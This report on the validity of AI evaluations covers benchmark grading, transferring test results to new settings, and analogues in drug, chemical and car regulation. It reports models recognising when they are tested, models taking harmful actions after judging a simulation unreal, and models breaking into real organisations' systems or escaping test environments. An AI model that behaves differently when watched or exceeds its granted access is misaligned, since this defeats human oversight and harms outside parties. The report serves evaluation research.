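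The interviewees were divided on whether this disagreement is a fault. One saw it as a barrier to a valid test. Another thought it reflected real differences, since a stereotype in a western country may not be one elsewhere, and wanted benchmarks to cover more points of view. A test with one correct label per item cannot do that. If a national institute sets the label, a local service that defines harm differently will get a precise score based on the institute's definition instead of its own.

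Machine grading works well when the score measures something close to what people care about. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed a developer of speech recognition who found benchmarks helpful because they count wrongly transcribed words, and transcribing words correctly is nearly the whole task. But a researcher building medical benchmarks found that multiple-choice questions did not reflect how models performed in the clinic, because clinical work does not take that form.

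A possible remedy is to have people grade part of every standard test. In GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI helped to build, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI says this takes a lot of resources. If people graded even a small sample by hand, testers would see when the automatic score and expert judgement start to diverge, although the graders would need a better rubric than the one that misled Gringras's physicians.

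### Models that recognise a test

A standard test may also be easier for a model to recognise. Standard tests reuse the same wording, layout and type of problem, and as more labs use them, more descriptions of them appear in training data. A model that can recite a problem from its identifier can probably also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The test results are misleading if the model then behaves differently than it would with real users.

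*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction served a real need. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

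The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on evaluation awareness. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, which suggests that the problem is growing. Different models responded best to different questions, and using one fixed set for all of them lowered some scores by up to 0.08. That is more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study, so a shared measure of evaluation awareness would have to standardise how testers choose the questions but let the questions vary between models.

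These scores show what models can do when asked directly, but not whether they notice tests without prompting or act on it if they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they act on it. It cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested, and a study that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

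*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Developers measure models' awareness of being tested in different ways, so readers cannot easily compare it across companies.

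A model that detects a test could behave worse if it thinks its actions have no consequences, though people mostly worry that it will behave better. Anthropic saw signs of this when it recreated a real security incident in a simulation. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

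Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how easily models can recognise a test and publish the figure with the results. A regulator could then give less weight to a good score on a test that every model recognises, though publishing the figure wouldn't make the test harder to recognise. Items based on real use should also help, and deployers have more of those than anyone else.

### One fault in several labs

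The incident that Anthropic recreated began with a mistake in the test environment. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had internet access, although their prompts stated that they didn't. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. All four occurred in evaluations built by an outside company, Irregular.

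Martin reported in August 2026 that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised real systems during Irregular's tests (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). An Irregular spokesperson attributed the three companies' incidents to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients had been affected.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web address, and the environment could reach the internet. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which helps to explain why nobody noticed them sooner. It also says labs usually expect results within 48 to 72 hours.

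Two other incidents in the same period had different causes. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by escaping from one of the company's own test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test after testers had deliberately given it internet access. A lab that shared no contractor and built everything itself could therefore still make a serious mistake.

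Shared infrastructure does allow one mistake to affect several labs at once, and it makes their results less independent. If three companies use the same faulty environment and get similar scores, the fault may be why the scores agree. Labs can also share gaps in what their tests cover. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this serious, partly because it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality. If every lab used one common suite, they could all have the same gap.

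On the other hand, a fault in shared infrastructure needs fixing only once, and an evaluator with good records can quickly warn all users. An opinion column, SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, recommends that buyers ask whether the evaluator could tell them, months later, which configuration their test had used. Irregular now plans to document each set-up with its customers and recheck evaluations before every run. A shared testing service would need to do at least that, and to have someone else confirm that its environments are isolated when they are meant to be. For the most serious risks, a second environment built by a different team would be worth the extra cost.

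### Does a pass replace local assessment?

A hospital that buys a chatbot that has passed a national institute's test may see little reason to pay for its own trial. The pass costs the hospital nothing, and managers can point to it if something goes wrong. Two of the developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed had similar worries. One thought companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations, so that they can say their product is fine. The other feared that benchmarks give model developers a false sense of safety.

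However, most people working on products in the two interview studies did not rely on public benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, of whom eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. Most used benchmarks to compare models, and they were more likely to reject a model for a bad score than to approve one for a good score. One product developer had never seen anybody decide on a launch because of a benchmark. But another said he got nervous when colleagues called a product ready because of its benchmark scores.

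Many of those working on products and policy built their own tests or checked answers by hand. One needed a private test because his company defined safety by its own policy, which no public benchmark covered. Industry developers in the later study gave similar accounts. They relied on attempts to break the system, user logs and user feedback, and kept changing their tests as they learned more.

Studies this small can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues interviewed four people in industry. If only half of all such developers relied on internal tests, four chosen at random would all do so about 6% of the time. The researchers instead recruited through their own contacts and social media. Hardy and colleagues also recruited partly through professional networks. Their only interviewee from a clinical occupation was a nurse, and most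 of the others had technical jobs. A small clinic without engineers would find it much harder to write its own tests, and might be more tempted to rely on a pass.

The studies also describe benchmarks that nobody had to pass. Hardy and colleagues finished their interviews two months before the Network was founded. Product teams ran their own tests because a high benchmark score did not protect them if the product failed. In research, where a high score can be enough to get a paper published, Hardy and colleagues found that people often accepted it as proof of progress. One interviewee said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark.

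If a regulator accepted a pass as sufficient, companies would be in a position more like the researchers', because they would be rewarded for the score itself. The fear of displacement is therefore more plausible for a compulsory test than the interviews suggest. But if a pass only made a product eligible for a local trial, the test would serve to rule out weak models, as benchmarks already did for Hardy's interviewees.

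Memorisation is less of a concern with local tests, because a model's developer is less likely to have trained on a clinic's private cases. But the team that wants to launch the product may also choose the cases, write the rubric and decide which failures count. Hardy and colleagues found that developers themselves usually did the extensive human testing. The team can adjust the product until it passes, much as a lab can train towards a public benchmark, so Goodhart's law applies even to a local test of 50 questions.

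Neither interview study measured how often this happens, and outsiders would struggle to find out because companies rarely share their internal tests. OpenAI's audits needed at least five engineers per problem, on benchmarks that much of the industry was already using. A clinic's own test may have only one reviewer, possibly the person who chose the product. Asking someone outside the product team to hold back some cases and grade the answers would reduce that conflict of interest with little extra work.

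## When does a result from one setting count as evidence in another?

A clinic that can't run a large test has to rely on results from elsewhere. People who plan schools, health projects and welfare programmes have faced the same problem for decades. In *Evidence-Based Policy: A Practical Guide to Doing It Better*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie ask what must be true before "it worked there" supports "it will work here".

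Weinberger (2014), in a review also titled *Evidence-Based Policy*, sets out their answer as an argument with three premises:

- the policy had a positive effect in the place where researchers studied it;
- it can play a similar causal role in the new place;
- the new place has the support factors, meaning the other things the policy needs in order to work.

A good study establishes only that the policy worked where researchers studied it. Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that the policy will help at least some people in the new place. The policy could still harm more people than it helps. Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) has the same limit, since it requires a complete set of support factors only for some individuals.

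How a policy works determines which support factors matter. Hardie (2012) gives the example of security cameras, which need enough police nearby to make an arrest likely. But if the cameras work by deterrence, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage.

### Nutrition in Bangladesh and class sizes in California

In 1980 the World Bank approved $32 million for a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu (World Bank, *India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project*). Health workers weighed children to find the malnourished, provided food at health centres and taught mothers to make better use of what they had. The project covered a rural population of about 9 million (Cartwright 2012, *Will This Policy Work for You?*). The Bank's evaluators credited it and other nutrition programmes in those areas with half to three quarters of the fall in malnutrition.

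The Bank used the project as the model for another in Bangladesh, which it approved in 1995. Cartwright cites an assessment by Save the Children UK, which found that after six years malnutrition was as common in project areas as elsewhere, although caregivers in project areas knew more about feeding children. The World Bank's *Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), by Howard White, was less negative: it found a limited effect, well below target, and rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory". Extra food did improve children's nutrition, especially among the most malnourished.

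Families often gave a child the project's food in place of the usual meal and gave that meal to someone else, so the food was not really extra. The project taught mothers, but they did not always decide what their children ate. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and a woman who lived with her mother-in-law usually had to defer to her at home.

Cartwright suspects that the two places shared a causal principle more abstract than "teach the mother". Under that principle, teaching improves a child's diet if it reaches someone who controls what food the family buys and how it is shared out, and who puts the child's interests first. Mothers in Tamil Nadu fitted that description, but mothers in Bangladesh often did not. Mothers-in-law can't be the whole explanation, because White described households with a mother-in-law as only a sizeable minority. He also found that people often failed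 to put what they had learned into practice.

Weinberger points out a difficulty with moving to a more abstract principle. "Teach the person who controls the food" fits the results from Tamil Nadu, but so might "teach the person who supervises the child", and following them would mean teaching different people in Bangladesh. Cartwright and Hardie offer little guidance on choosing between such descriptions. White learned about the role of mothers-in-law in Bangladesh from anthropological studies, and more data from India would not have supplied that knowledge.

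An AI evaluation result may not hold in a new setting, even one that copies the same procedure. Suppose a hospital finds that having a nurse read a chatbot's answers before patients do removes most of the dangerous ones. The benefit may have come from the nurse knowing enough to notice an omission and having the time and authority to correct it. A clinic could require a nurse to read every answer and still lose the benefit if its nurses lack that knowledge, time or authority.

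Cartwright and Hardie's other case is about support factors. Smaller classes improved reading scores in Tennessee, but a similar policy failed in California, which had too few teachers and classrooms. Smaller classes may well help Californian children in the same way if each class has a teacher and a room.

Cartwright and Hardie recommend a "horizontal search" for the support factors and a "vertical search" for the right level of description. Weinberger thinks the horizontal search is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. A state with no spare teachers should clearly not cut class sizes, but one with slightly fewer teachers than Tennessee can't tell from a list of support factors how much of the benefit it would lose, or whether better teachers would make up for the shortage.

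### What a randomised trial establishes

Many policymakers regard randomised trials as the best evidence that a policy works. Cartwright argues that advocates of these trials often fail to distinguish three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A trial is especially good evidence only for the first claim.

She explains why with a simple equation for the outcome *Y* of each participant *u*:

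Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

*X* is 1 for people who receive the policy and 0 for the rest. The term *b* is the difference the policy makes to each person, while *a* and *W* cover the baseline and other causes. In an ideal trial, random assignment makes *a*, *b* and *W* the same on average in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the average of *b*.

The term *b* includes all the support factors without showing them separately, and it can differ from person to person. Suppose, with invented figures, that smaller classes raise a child's score by 6 points with a trained teacher and lower it by 2 points with an untrained one. If three quarters of the children in a trial have trained teachers, the average gain is 4 points. In a district where only a quarter do, the same policy has an average effect of zero. The trial result was correct, and smaller classes affect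 each type of child in the same way in both places, but the averages differ because a smaller share of the district's children have trained teachers.

The two averages are sure to match only if every combination of support factors is equally common in both places. Cartwright therefore criticises advice from the US Department of Education to look for successful trials in "school settings similar to yours". Similarity is vague unless somebody knows which factors matter. Copying the trial's mix is also wasteful, because the invented district would get a larger average gain than the trial did if it cut class sizes only where it has trained teachers.

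The economist Angus Deaton, whom Cartwright quotes, concludes that evidence from randomised trials "has no special priority". He wants researchers to investigate whether, why and in what circumstances projects work. For example, the Mexican programme Progresa paid mothers if they took part in prenatal care and nutritional monitoring and their children went to school regularly. Randomised evidence of its success helped persuade about thirty countries to adopt cash-transfer programmes. But its founder, Santiago Levy, has said that such a programme would obviously fail in many of the places that want one, in some because families would have to attend clinics that don't exist.

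Trials are still useful for finding out what caused a result, because an argument about a new place needs a sound starting point and people's unaided judgements of cause are often wrong. But a trial can't show that its support factors exist elsewhere.

### Adjusting a result for different users

If researchers know which factors matter and how common each one is in the new setting, they can sometimes calculate the result there. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal theory of when this is possible. Their simplest transport formula is:

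P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

The symbols mean:

- *x* is the policy or system, and do(*x*) means that somebody puts it in place, as opposed to observing people who chose it for themselves;
- *y* is the outcome, such as a harmful answer;
- *z* is the type of case, such as the language of a conversation;
- P is a probability in the original study, and P∗ is a probability in the new setting;
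- the vertical bar means "given";
- Σz means "add up over every type of case".

To use the formula, an evaluator multiplies the failure rate for each type of case in the original study by that type's share of cases in the new setting, then adds the results. This works only if the system fails equally often in both settings for each type of case, or P∗(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z). The types must therefore capture every difference between the settings that changes the failure rate. They must also describe the cases as they were before the system acted. Grouping cases by the number of turns in a conversation may break this rule, because a poor answer can lead the user to ask more questions.

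*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the study must have had some chance of including every type of case, because no calculation can recover the result for people the researchers could never have sampled. The paper's example is a trial of whether AI helps programmers find faults in code. Students are easier to recruit than senior engineers and may benefit more from the help, so a trial made up mostly of students could exaggerate the average benefit.

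Frattini and colleagues simulated such a trial 50 times, with a true average effect of 16.7. Simply comparing the two groups greatly overestimated this effect. Two transport methods came much closer, but the one that reweights participants gave widely varying estimates because a few senior engineers had to represent many. The simulation shows that the methods work when their assumptions hold, as they did here because the researchers made experience the only factor that changed the effect.

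In another invented example, a developer tests a chatbot for a health advice line and counts an answer as a failure if following it could cause serious harm. The advice line then opens in a region where half the conversations are in Swahili.

| Type of conversation | Failure rate in the test | Share of the test | Share of the advice line |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, single-turn | 1% | 80% | 20% |
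| English, multi-turn | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Swahili | 12% | 5% | 50% |
| All conversations | | 2.0% overall | 7.4% overall |

The developer's overall rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.0%. With the advice line's mix, the rate is 0.20 × 1% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.50 × 12% = 7.4%. If the advice line had set a limit of 5% and relied on the published average, it would have launched a system that exceeded that limit.

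The adjusted figure is also much less certain. If the test had 1,000 conversations, only 50 were in Swahili, and about 6 of those failed. The 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.9 percentage points for the developer's 2.0% and ±4.6 points for the adjusted 7.4%. As in Frattini and colleagues' simulation, a small part of the test now represents a large part of the population.

Suppose the advice line adds a retrieval tool that looks up local medical pages before the chatbot answers. Some of the Swahili pages are out of date, and the failure rate in Swahili rises to 20%. The true overall rate is then 0.20 × 1% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.50 × 20% = 11.4%. Reweighting the developer's results would still give 7.4%, however large the original test was, because the developer measured the 12% Swahili failure rate on a system without the tool. To detect the change, evaluators would need results from the system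 in use.

### When two sound results don't add up

The advice line had one test to rely on, but most decisions about AI draw on several studies by different people. A developer may report a benchmark score, and someone else may study how well human reviewers catch a product's errors. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that each study can be sound and the conclusion that people draw from them together can still be unjustified. He writes this as:

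Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even if the evidence for each of two steps in an argument is good enough for its intended use, the evidence for taking one step after the other may not be.

Results from two studies can be combined only if the second study starts where the first ends. To check this, Reynolds compares the system they describe, the cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Together, these results don't show that the lawyers' final memos are reliable, because neither study measured how often the product misses a case that decides the matter. If that happens in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't check for missing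 cases, a fifth of the memos are seriously wrong.

Reynolds describes how companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. In a later evaluation, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Two results can match on all five points and still give a wrong answer when combined. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two systems each write 1,000 drafts. The system with the higher benchmark score makes 50 serious errors and the other makes 450. Reviewers catch 90% of the 500 errors overall. They catch only 20 of the first system's errors, which are mostly omissions and hard to see, but 430 of the second system's, which are mostly invented citations. After review, 30 errors remain from the first system and 20 from the second. Applying the 90% rate to each system would have predicted 5 and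 45.

The catch rate must therefore apply to the system in question. If *B* is the benchmark score, *D* the draft's quality and *Z* the final result after review, the calculation requires P(*Z* | *D*, *B*), the chance of each final result given both the draft's quality and the score. A study of reviewers usually gives only P(*Z* | *D*). The two are interchangeable if the final result doesn't depend on the score once the draft's quality is known, but in this example it does.

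Reynolds also works through a longer example with made-up results. An Ontario law firm wants to use an AI tool for two kinds of employment question, and tests it on 200 past requests of each kind. It will accept serious defects in at most 3% of memos after lawyer review. For questions about termination clauses, 1 of 200 memos is defective, and the upper confidence bound of 2.35% is within the limit. For questions about notice periods, 18 of 200 are defective and even the lower bound is 5.90%, so the firm should not use the tool for them in this way. When the testers add irrelevant cases to the search results for termination clauses, 2 of 200 memos are defective. The upper bound is then 3.11%, so the test doesn't establish whether the defect rate is within the limit.

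The firm's results don't confirm the developer's benchmark. The firm tested only one system, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some memos were defective. The firm would need to test several systems to find out whether benchmark scores predict defects in its memos. For this decision, it can use the local study instead of the benchmark, without settling whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general.

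Developers can make their results easier to use elsewhere by publishing more than an average. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. A model's average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but its scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, with gains and losses mostly cancelling out. Similarly, the advice line could adjust the developer's results only because it knew all three failure rates, and could not have done so from the 2.0% figure alone.

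### Stating how far a result reaches

Wording claims more cautiously helps prevent some mistakes in applying a result from one setting to another. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. The paper applies this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Extending the claim to other sciences needs more evidence, and the score largely does not support claims about general reasoning.

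*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for claims based on trials with people. A claim should name the population and task, the type of access to AI, the estimated effect and its uncertainty, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. It should then state that applying the result beyond this scope requires additional evidence.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits the template well. Over eight weeks in a supplied laboratory, the share of novices who completed the core tasks was about 1.4 percentage points lower with mid-2025 models and internet access than with internet access alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 points, and claims beyond this scope require additional evidence. Written this way, the result is hard to misreport as showing that AI doesn't help people make viruses.

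The template is part of a framework of 33 guidelines under five principles, which cover whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, how far the result generalises, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check the work. For new claims about cause, the guidelines lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. They also cite evidence that when researchers in the social and behavioural sciences repeat studies with new data, the effects are typically less than half their original size. If AI trials are similar, a reported effect may be too large even before anyone applies it to another setting.

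Nobody has yet shown that studies that follow the framework are better. The framework also does not specify what counts as "additional evidence". Cartwright and Hardie's account is more helpful here because it directs researchers to the causal role and the support factors.

### Would such strictness make evidence useless elsewhere?

Requiring this much support for every transfer may seem to stop any result from counting outside the place that produced it. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, economists who favour randomised trials, are more relaxed about transfer. In a passage Cartwright quotes, they write that people who analyse data for a living probably believe that cases differ little enough for the past to be informative about the future.

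Cartwright agrees that evidence from one setting can apply in a very different one. Galileo measured the effect of gravity on balls rolling down slopes, and a century later Euler could use that result to calculate the paths of cannonballs, because a well-supported theory explained what the two situations had in common. She is less sure about Angrist and Pischke's example, in which a study of vendors at baseball stadiums is supposed to show how workers in general respond to a temporary rise in pay. The study can measure the vendors' response, but it can't show that other workers share it. Cartwright also warns against the opposite mistake of rejecting a policy that would have worked, so demanding a full local trial every time also carries a risk.

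Weinberger raises the more serious problem that policymakers would have to judge causal roles and support factors from their background knowledge, when doubts about such judgements are the reason for running trials. He suggests testing the explanation as well. In one of Cartwright and Hardie's examples, a nurse was unusually quick to recognise a disease in infants. She worked out that she was noticing changes in their colour, activity and appetite, and the hospital taught other nurses to look for the same signs. Researchers can check an explanation like hers by measuring how much each sign contributes to the diagnosis.

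AI researchers can also test explanations for a result. Gringras restored the answer options that the map-reduce scaffold had dropped, to test whether their absence explained the fall in scores. A deployer with a different model can learn more from that explanation than from the average fall.

Reynolds answers the objection that his standard is too strict by making the evidence required depend on the claim. A firm that can't afford his full study could audit some closed files, run the tool alongside ordinary work for a while and keep a log of incidents. That would justify a narrower use, with rare failures still listed as unknown. When the developer updates the model, the firm has to retest whatever the update could have changed, but it can keep its definitions, reference answers and scoring rules. Reynolds admits that people could abuse this flexibility by narrowing a failed claim until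 it passes. Writing the claim down before the test makes that harder, though it won't help if nobody thinks of an important difference between the settings.

Specifying what has to carry over can also reduce testing. On the advice line, the overall failure rate is 1.4 percentage points from the English conversations plus half the Swahili rate. If the service will accept 10% overall, it mainly needs to know whether the Swahili rate is above 17.2%. Even if both English rates doubled, the total would rise by only 1.4 points, so most of the local testing should be in Swahili with the retrieval tool switched on.

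About 200 such conversations would usually be enough to tell a failure rate of 20% from the developer's 12%. Showing that a 20% rate is above the 17.2% limit would take around 1,500. A service that couldn't test that many could switch the tool off for Swahili, which would return its system to the version the developer tested.

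## How have other fields joined a common test to local evidence?

The advice line's local test would check whether the result of a larger test elsewhere still holds. Drug regulators have used small tests like this, called bridging studies, since the 1990s. Governments have divided the work differently for chemicals, cars and social programmes.

| | What is common | What is local | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
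| Medicines | Trial data that meet the regulator's standards | A bridging study, if the regulator has doubts | The regulator in the new region |
| Chemicals | Test methods, laboratory standards and the resulting data | Judgements about exposure and acceptable risk | Each government |
| Cars in the EU | A laboratory driving cycle | Road tests and records from cars in use | National authorities approve models under EU rules |
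| Home visits for young mothers | The programme's design and schedule | Existing services, and a new trial | National government and local health services |

### Medicines: foreign trials and bridging studies

A company that has tested a medicine in American patients may want to sell it in Japan. Regulators used to ask companies to repeat much of the testing in the new country, which delayed treatments and wasted money. *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), a guideline usually known as E5, gave regulators a way to avoid this repetition. It was issued by ICH, which brought together regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States.

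Under E5, a regulator first checks whether the company's trials meet the regulator's standards, wherever they took place. It then judges whether the results apply to its population. If it has doubts, it can ask for a bridging study, a limited study in the new region that lets the regulator extrapolate from the foreign data.

The "ethnic factors" in the title cover more than the name suggests. Some are intrinsic, such as genes, age, weight and how well the liver works. Others are extrinsic, such as diet, language, local medical practice and whether patients take their medicine as prescribed. The amount of local evidence depends on how sensitive the medicine is to these factors:

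- The regulator may need no bridging study if the medicine is insensitive to them and medical practice is similar in both regions.
- If the medicine is sensitive and the populations differ, but doctors in the new region know this class of drug, a short study of its effect on something like blood pressure may be enough.
- If the class is unfamiliar, medical practice differs or the right dose is in doubt, the company will usually have to run a controlled clinical trial.

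If the bridging study finds similar effects, the regulator can use the foreign data. If the medicine is as safe and effective at a different dose, the regulator can often use the data and adjust the dose. If the study fails to confirm that the medicine is safe and effective, the company needs to run more clinical trials.

The cholesterol-lowering drug rosuvastatin worked in different populations, but the approved doses differed. Asian people who took it had about twice as much of the drug in their blood as white people on the same dose. It still worked well in a trial of several doses in Japanese patients, and Japan approved a starting dose of 2.5 mg and a maximum of 20 mg, compared with a maximum of 40 mg in the United States.

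A bridging study is too small to find rare harms. ICH estimates that it generally takes about 300 patients to detect a serious side effect with a rate of around 1%. With 300 patients, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, a 95% chance would require about 30,000 patients.

E5 is still in force in Europe. *Implications of ICH-E5* (Gupta, 2011) credits it with greatly changing how companies develop drugs for several regions at once. ICH hoped that regulators would need fewer bridging studies as they gained experience with foreign data.

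Regulators can decide how much local evidence they need because pharmacologists know a good deal about why medicines affect people differently. For example, a medicine's effects are more likely to vary between populations if the body breaks it down through a single enzyme. AI evaluators have no comparable list of warning signs. Gringras had to test both Claude Opus and Llama 4 to discover that the map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus give in to users more often and Llama 4 less often.

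An AI system can also change the setting it works in. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews software that learns a sequence of treatment decisions from past results. A treatment policy that works in one hospital may fail in another with different records or staffing. Even if it works at first, its decisions change the condition of the patients it deals with next, so it may face cases unlike those in its training data. Zhao therefore recommends monitoring after launch as well as testing in each new setting.

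### Rating evidence separately from the recommendation

Panels that write medical guidelines rarely have a bridging study for every place that will use their advice. Many use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of their evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if unfavourable results probably went unpublished, or if the evidence is indirect. Evidence is indirect when the patients, treatment, comparison or outcomes in a study differ from those the panel has to decide about.

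A panel advising on medical chatbots could apply this to Bean and colleagues' British trial. The participants weren't ill, the models are now old, and the researchers measured whether people named a relevant condition rather than whether they recovered. The panel would probably lower the rating by one or two levels for indirectness, even if the researchers ran the trial well.

The panel makes its recommendation in a separate step, in which it also considers the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value and what the health service can afford. Panels in two health services can therefore agree on the evidence and make different recommendations.

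AI evaluations often combine these two steps. When a lab reports that a model is "below the threshold", it gives a measurement and a judgement about acceptable risk in one phrase. Even with GRADE, readers would not know how much a result will change in a new place, and two panels may disagree about how indirect a study is. Readers would still need to know which support factors matter, as Cartwright and Hardie argue.

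### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a binding decision on chemical safety data in 1981. Under this system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, a member country must accept data from another member for assessment if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (OECD, *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*). Countries outside the OECD can also join, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa are full participants.

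A test guideline sets out how to measure one property of a chemical, such as whether it irritates skin. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory is run. According to the OECD, this includes how it lays out testing and storage areas, cleans and calibrates equipment, cares for test animals, and records and archives results. Inspectors in each country visit laboratories and audit individual studies to check that they follow good laboratory practice. A 1989 agreement, described in OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021), provides the framework for countries to recognise each other's checks.

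All three parts are necessary. Without the guidelines, two careful laboratories could measure different things. Without good laboratory practice and inspections, a Canadian regulator would have little reason to trust records from a Korean laboratory it had never visited.

The 1981 decision covers data but not the conclusions that governments draw from them. A laboratory can measure what dose of a pesticide kills fish, and that result should hold in any country. The risk to fish also depends on how much pesticide farmers use, how they spray it and whether it drains into rivers. A country that grows rice in flooded fields may therefore ban a product that a drier country allows. Governments also differ in how much risk they will accept, and they would probably not have signed a treaty-like commitment that took this choice away.

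The OECD estimates that this work saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs (OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*). About two thirds of the gross savings come from pesticides, and the calculation is simple:

Annual saving = *n* × *c* × (*r* − 1) × *q*

Here *n* is the number of new pesticides each year (11), *c* is the cost of testing one (€21.5 million), *r* is the average number of regions where companies sell it (3.5), and *q* is the share of tests that companies would have to repeat in each additional region without the system (35%). The result is about €207 million.

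The least certain number is *q*, because nobody can observe what would happen without the system. The OECD took it from surveys of industry and considers it conservative. If the true share were 10%, the saving on pesticides would be about €59 million, still several times the cost of the whole programme (€8.4 million). The estimate was €177 million in 2010, but nearly half of the increase since then comes from counting biocides, such as disinfectants, for the first time.

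The system also reduces animal testing. The OECD estimates that companies use about 25,000 animals a year to test new industrial chemicals and would use about 58,000 without it. Some of this reduction comes from shared methods for predicting a chemical's properties without a new experiment.

Governments testing AI could benefit from the same division between data and decisions. A national institute could accept another's test results without agreeing that the model is safe enough to release. But a chemical has the same structure in every country, whereas two services can offer the same AI model with different filters, tools and limits. Before accepting the data, an institute would have to confirm that the other had tested the same product.

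When companies began to make nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, the OECD organised tests to find out whether its existing chemical safety guidelines still worked, and it has since adapted some of them. AI evaluators face the same question whenever developers add a new ability, such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

### Cars: the laboratory and the road

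The chemicals system is based on the assumption that a good laboratory's results also hold outside the laboratory. European car regulators made a similar assumption about fuel use, which proved increasingly wrong.

The EU's official emissions test was done on rollers in a laboratory, with each car following a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. Controlled conditions made the results reproducible and allowed fair comparisons between car models. In 2009 the EU introduced mandatory targets for carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, with penalties for manufacturers that missed them. Official emissions then fell by about 3% a year, compared with 1% before.

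Emissions on the road fell much less than the official figures did. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), published by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Road emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% in 2001 and by 39% in 2017.

Official emissions fell 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. With the gap added, emissions on the road fell only 10%, from roughly 184 to 165 grams. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost an average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel.

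Some of the gap comes from wind, rain, hills and other driving conditions that a laboratory leaves out, but these cannot easily explain why it grew so much. Earlier reports in the series found sharp increases when manufacturers redesigned a model, which suggests that they were designing for the test. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* also cites leeway in the certification procedure as a cause. The gap grew in China, Japan and the United States as well, but ICCT (2017) found the steepest growth in the EU.

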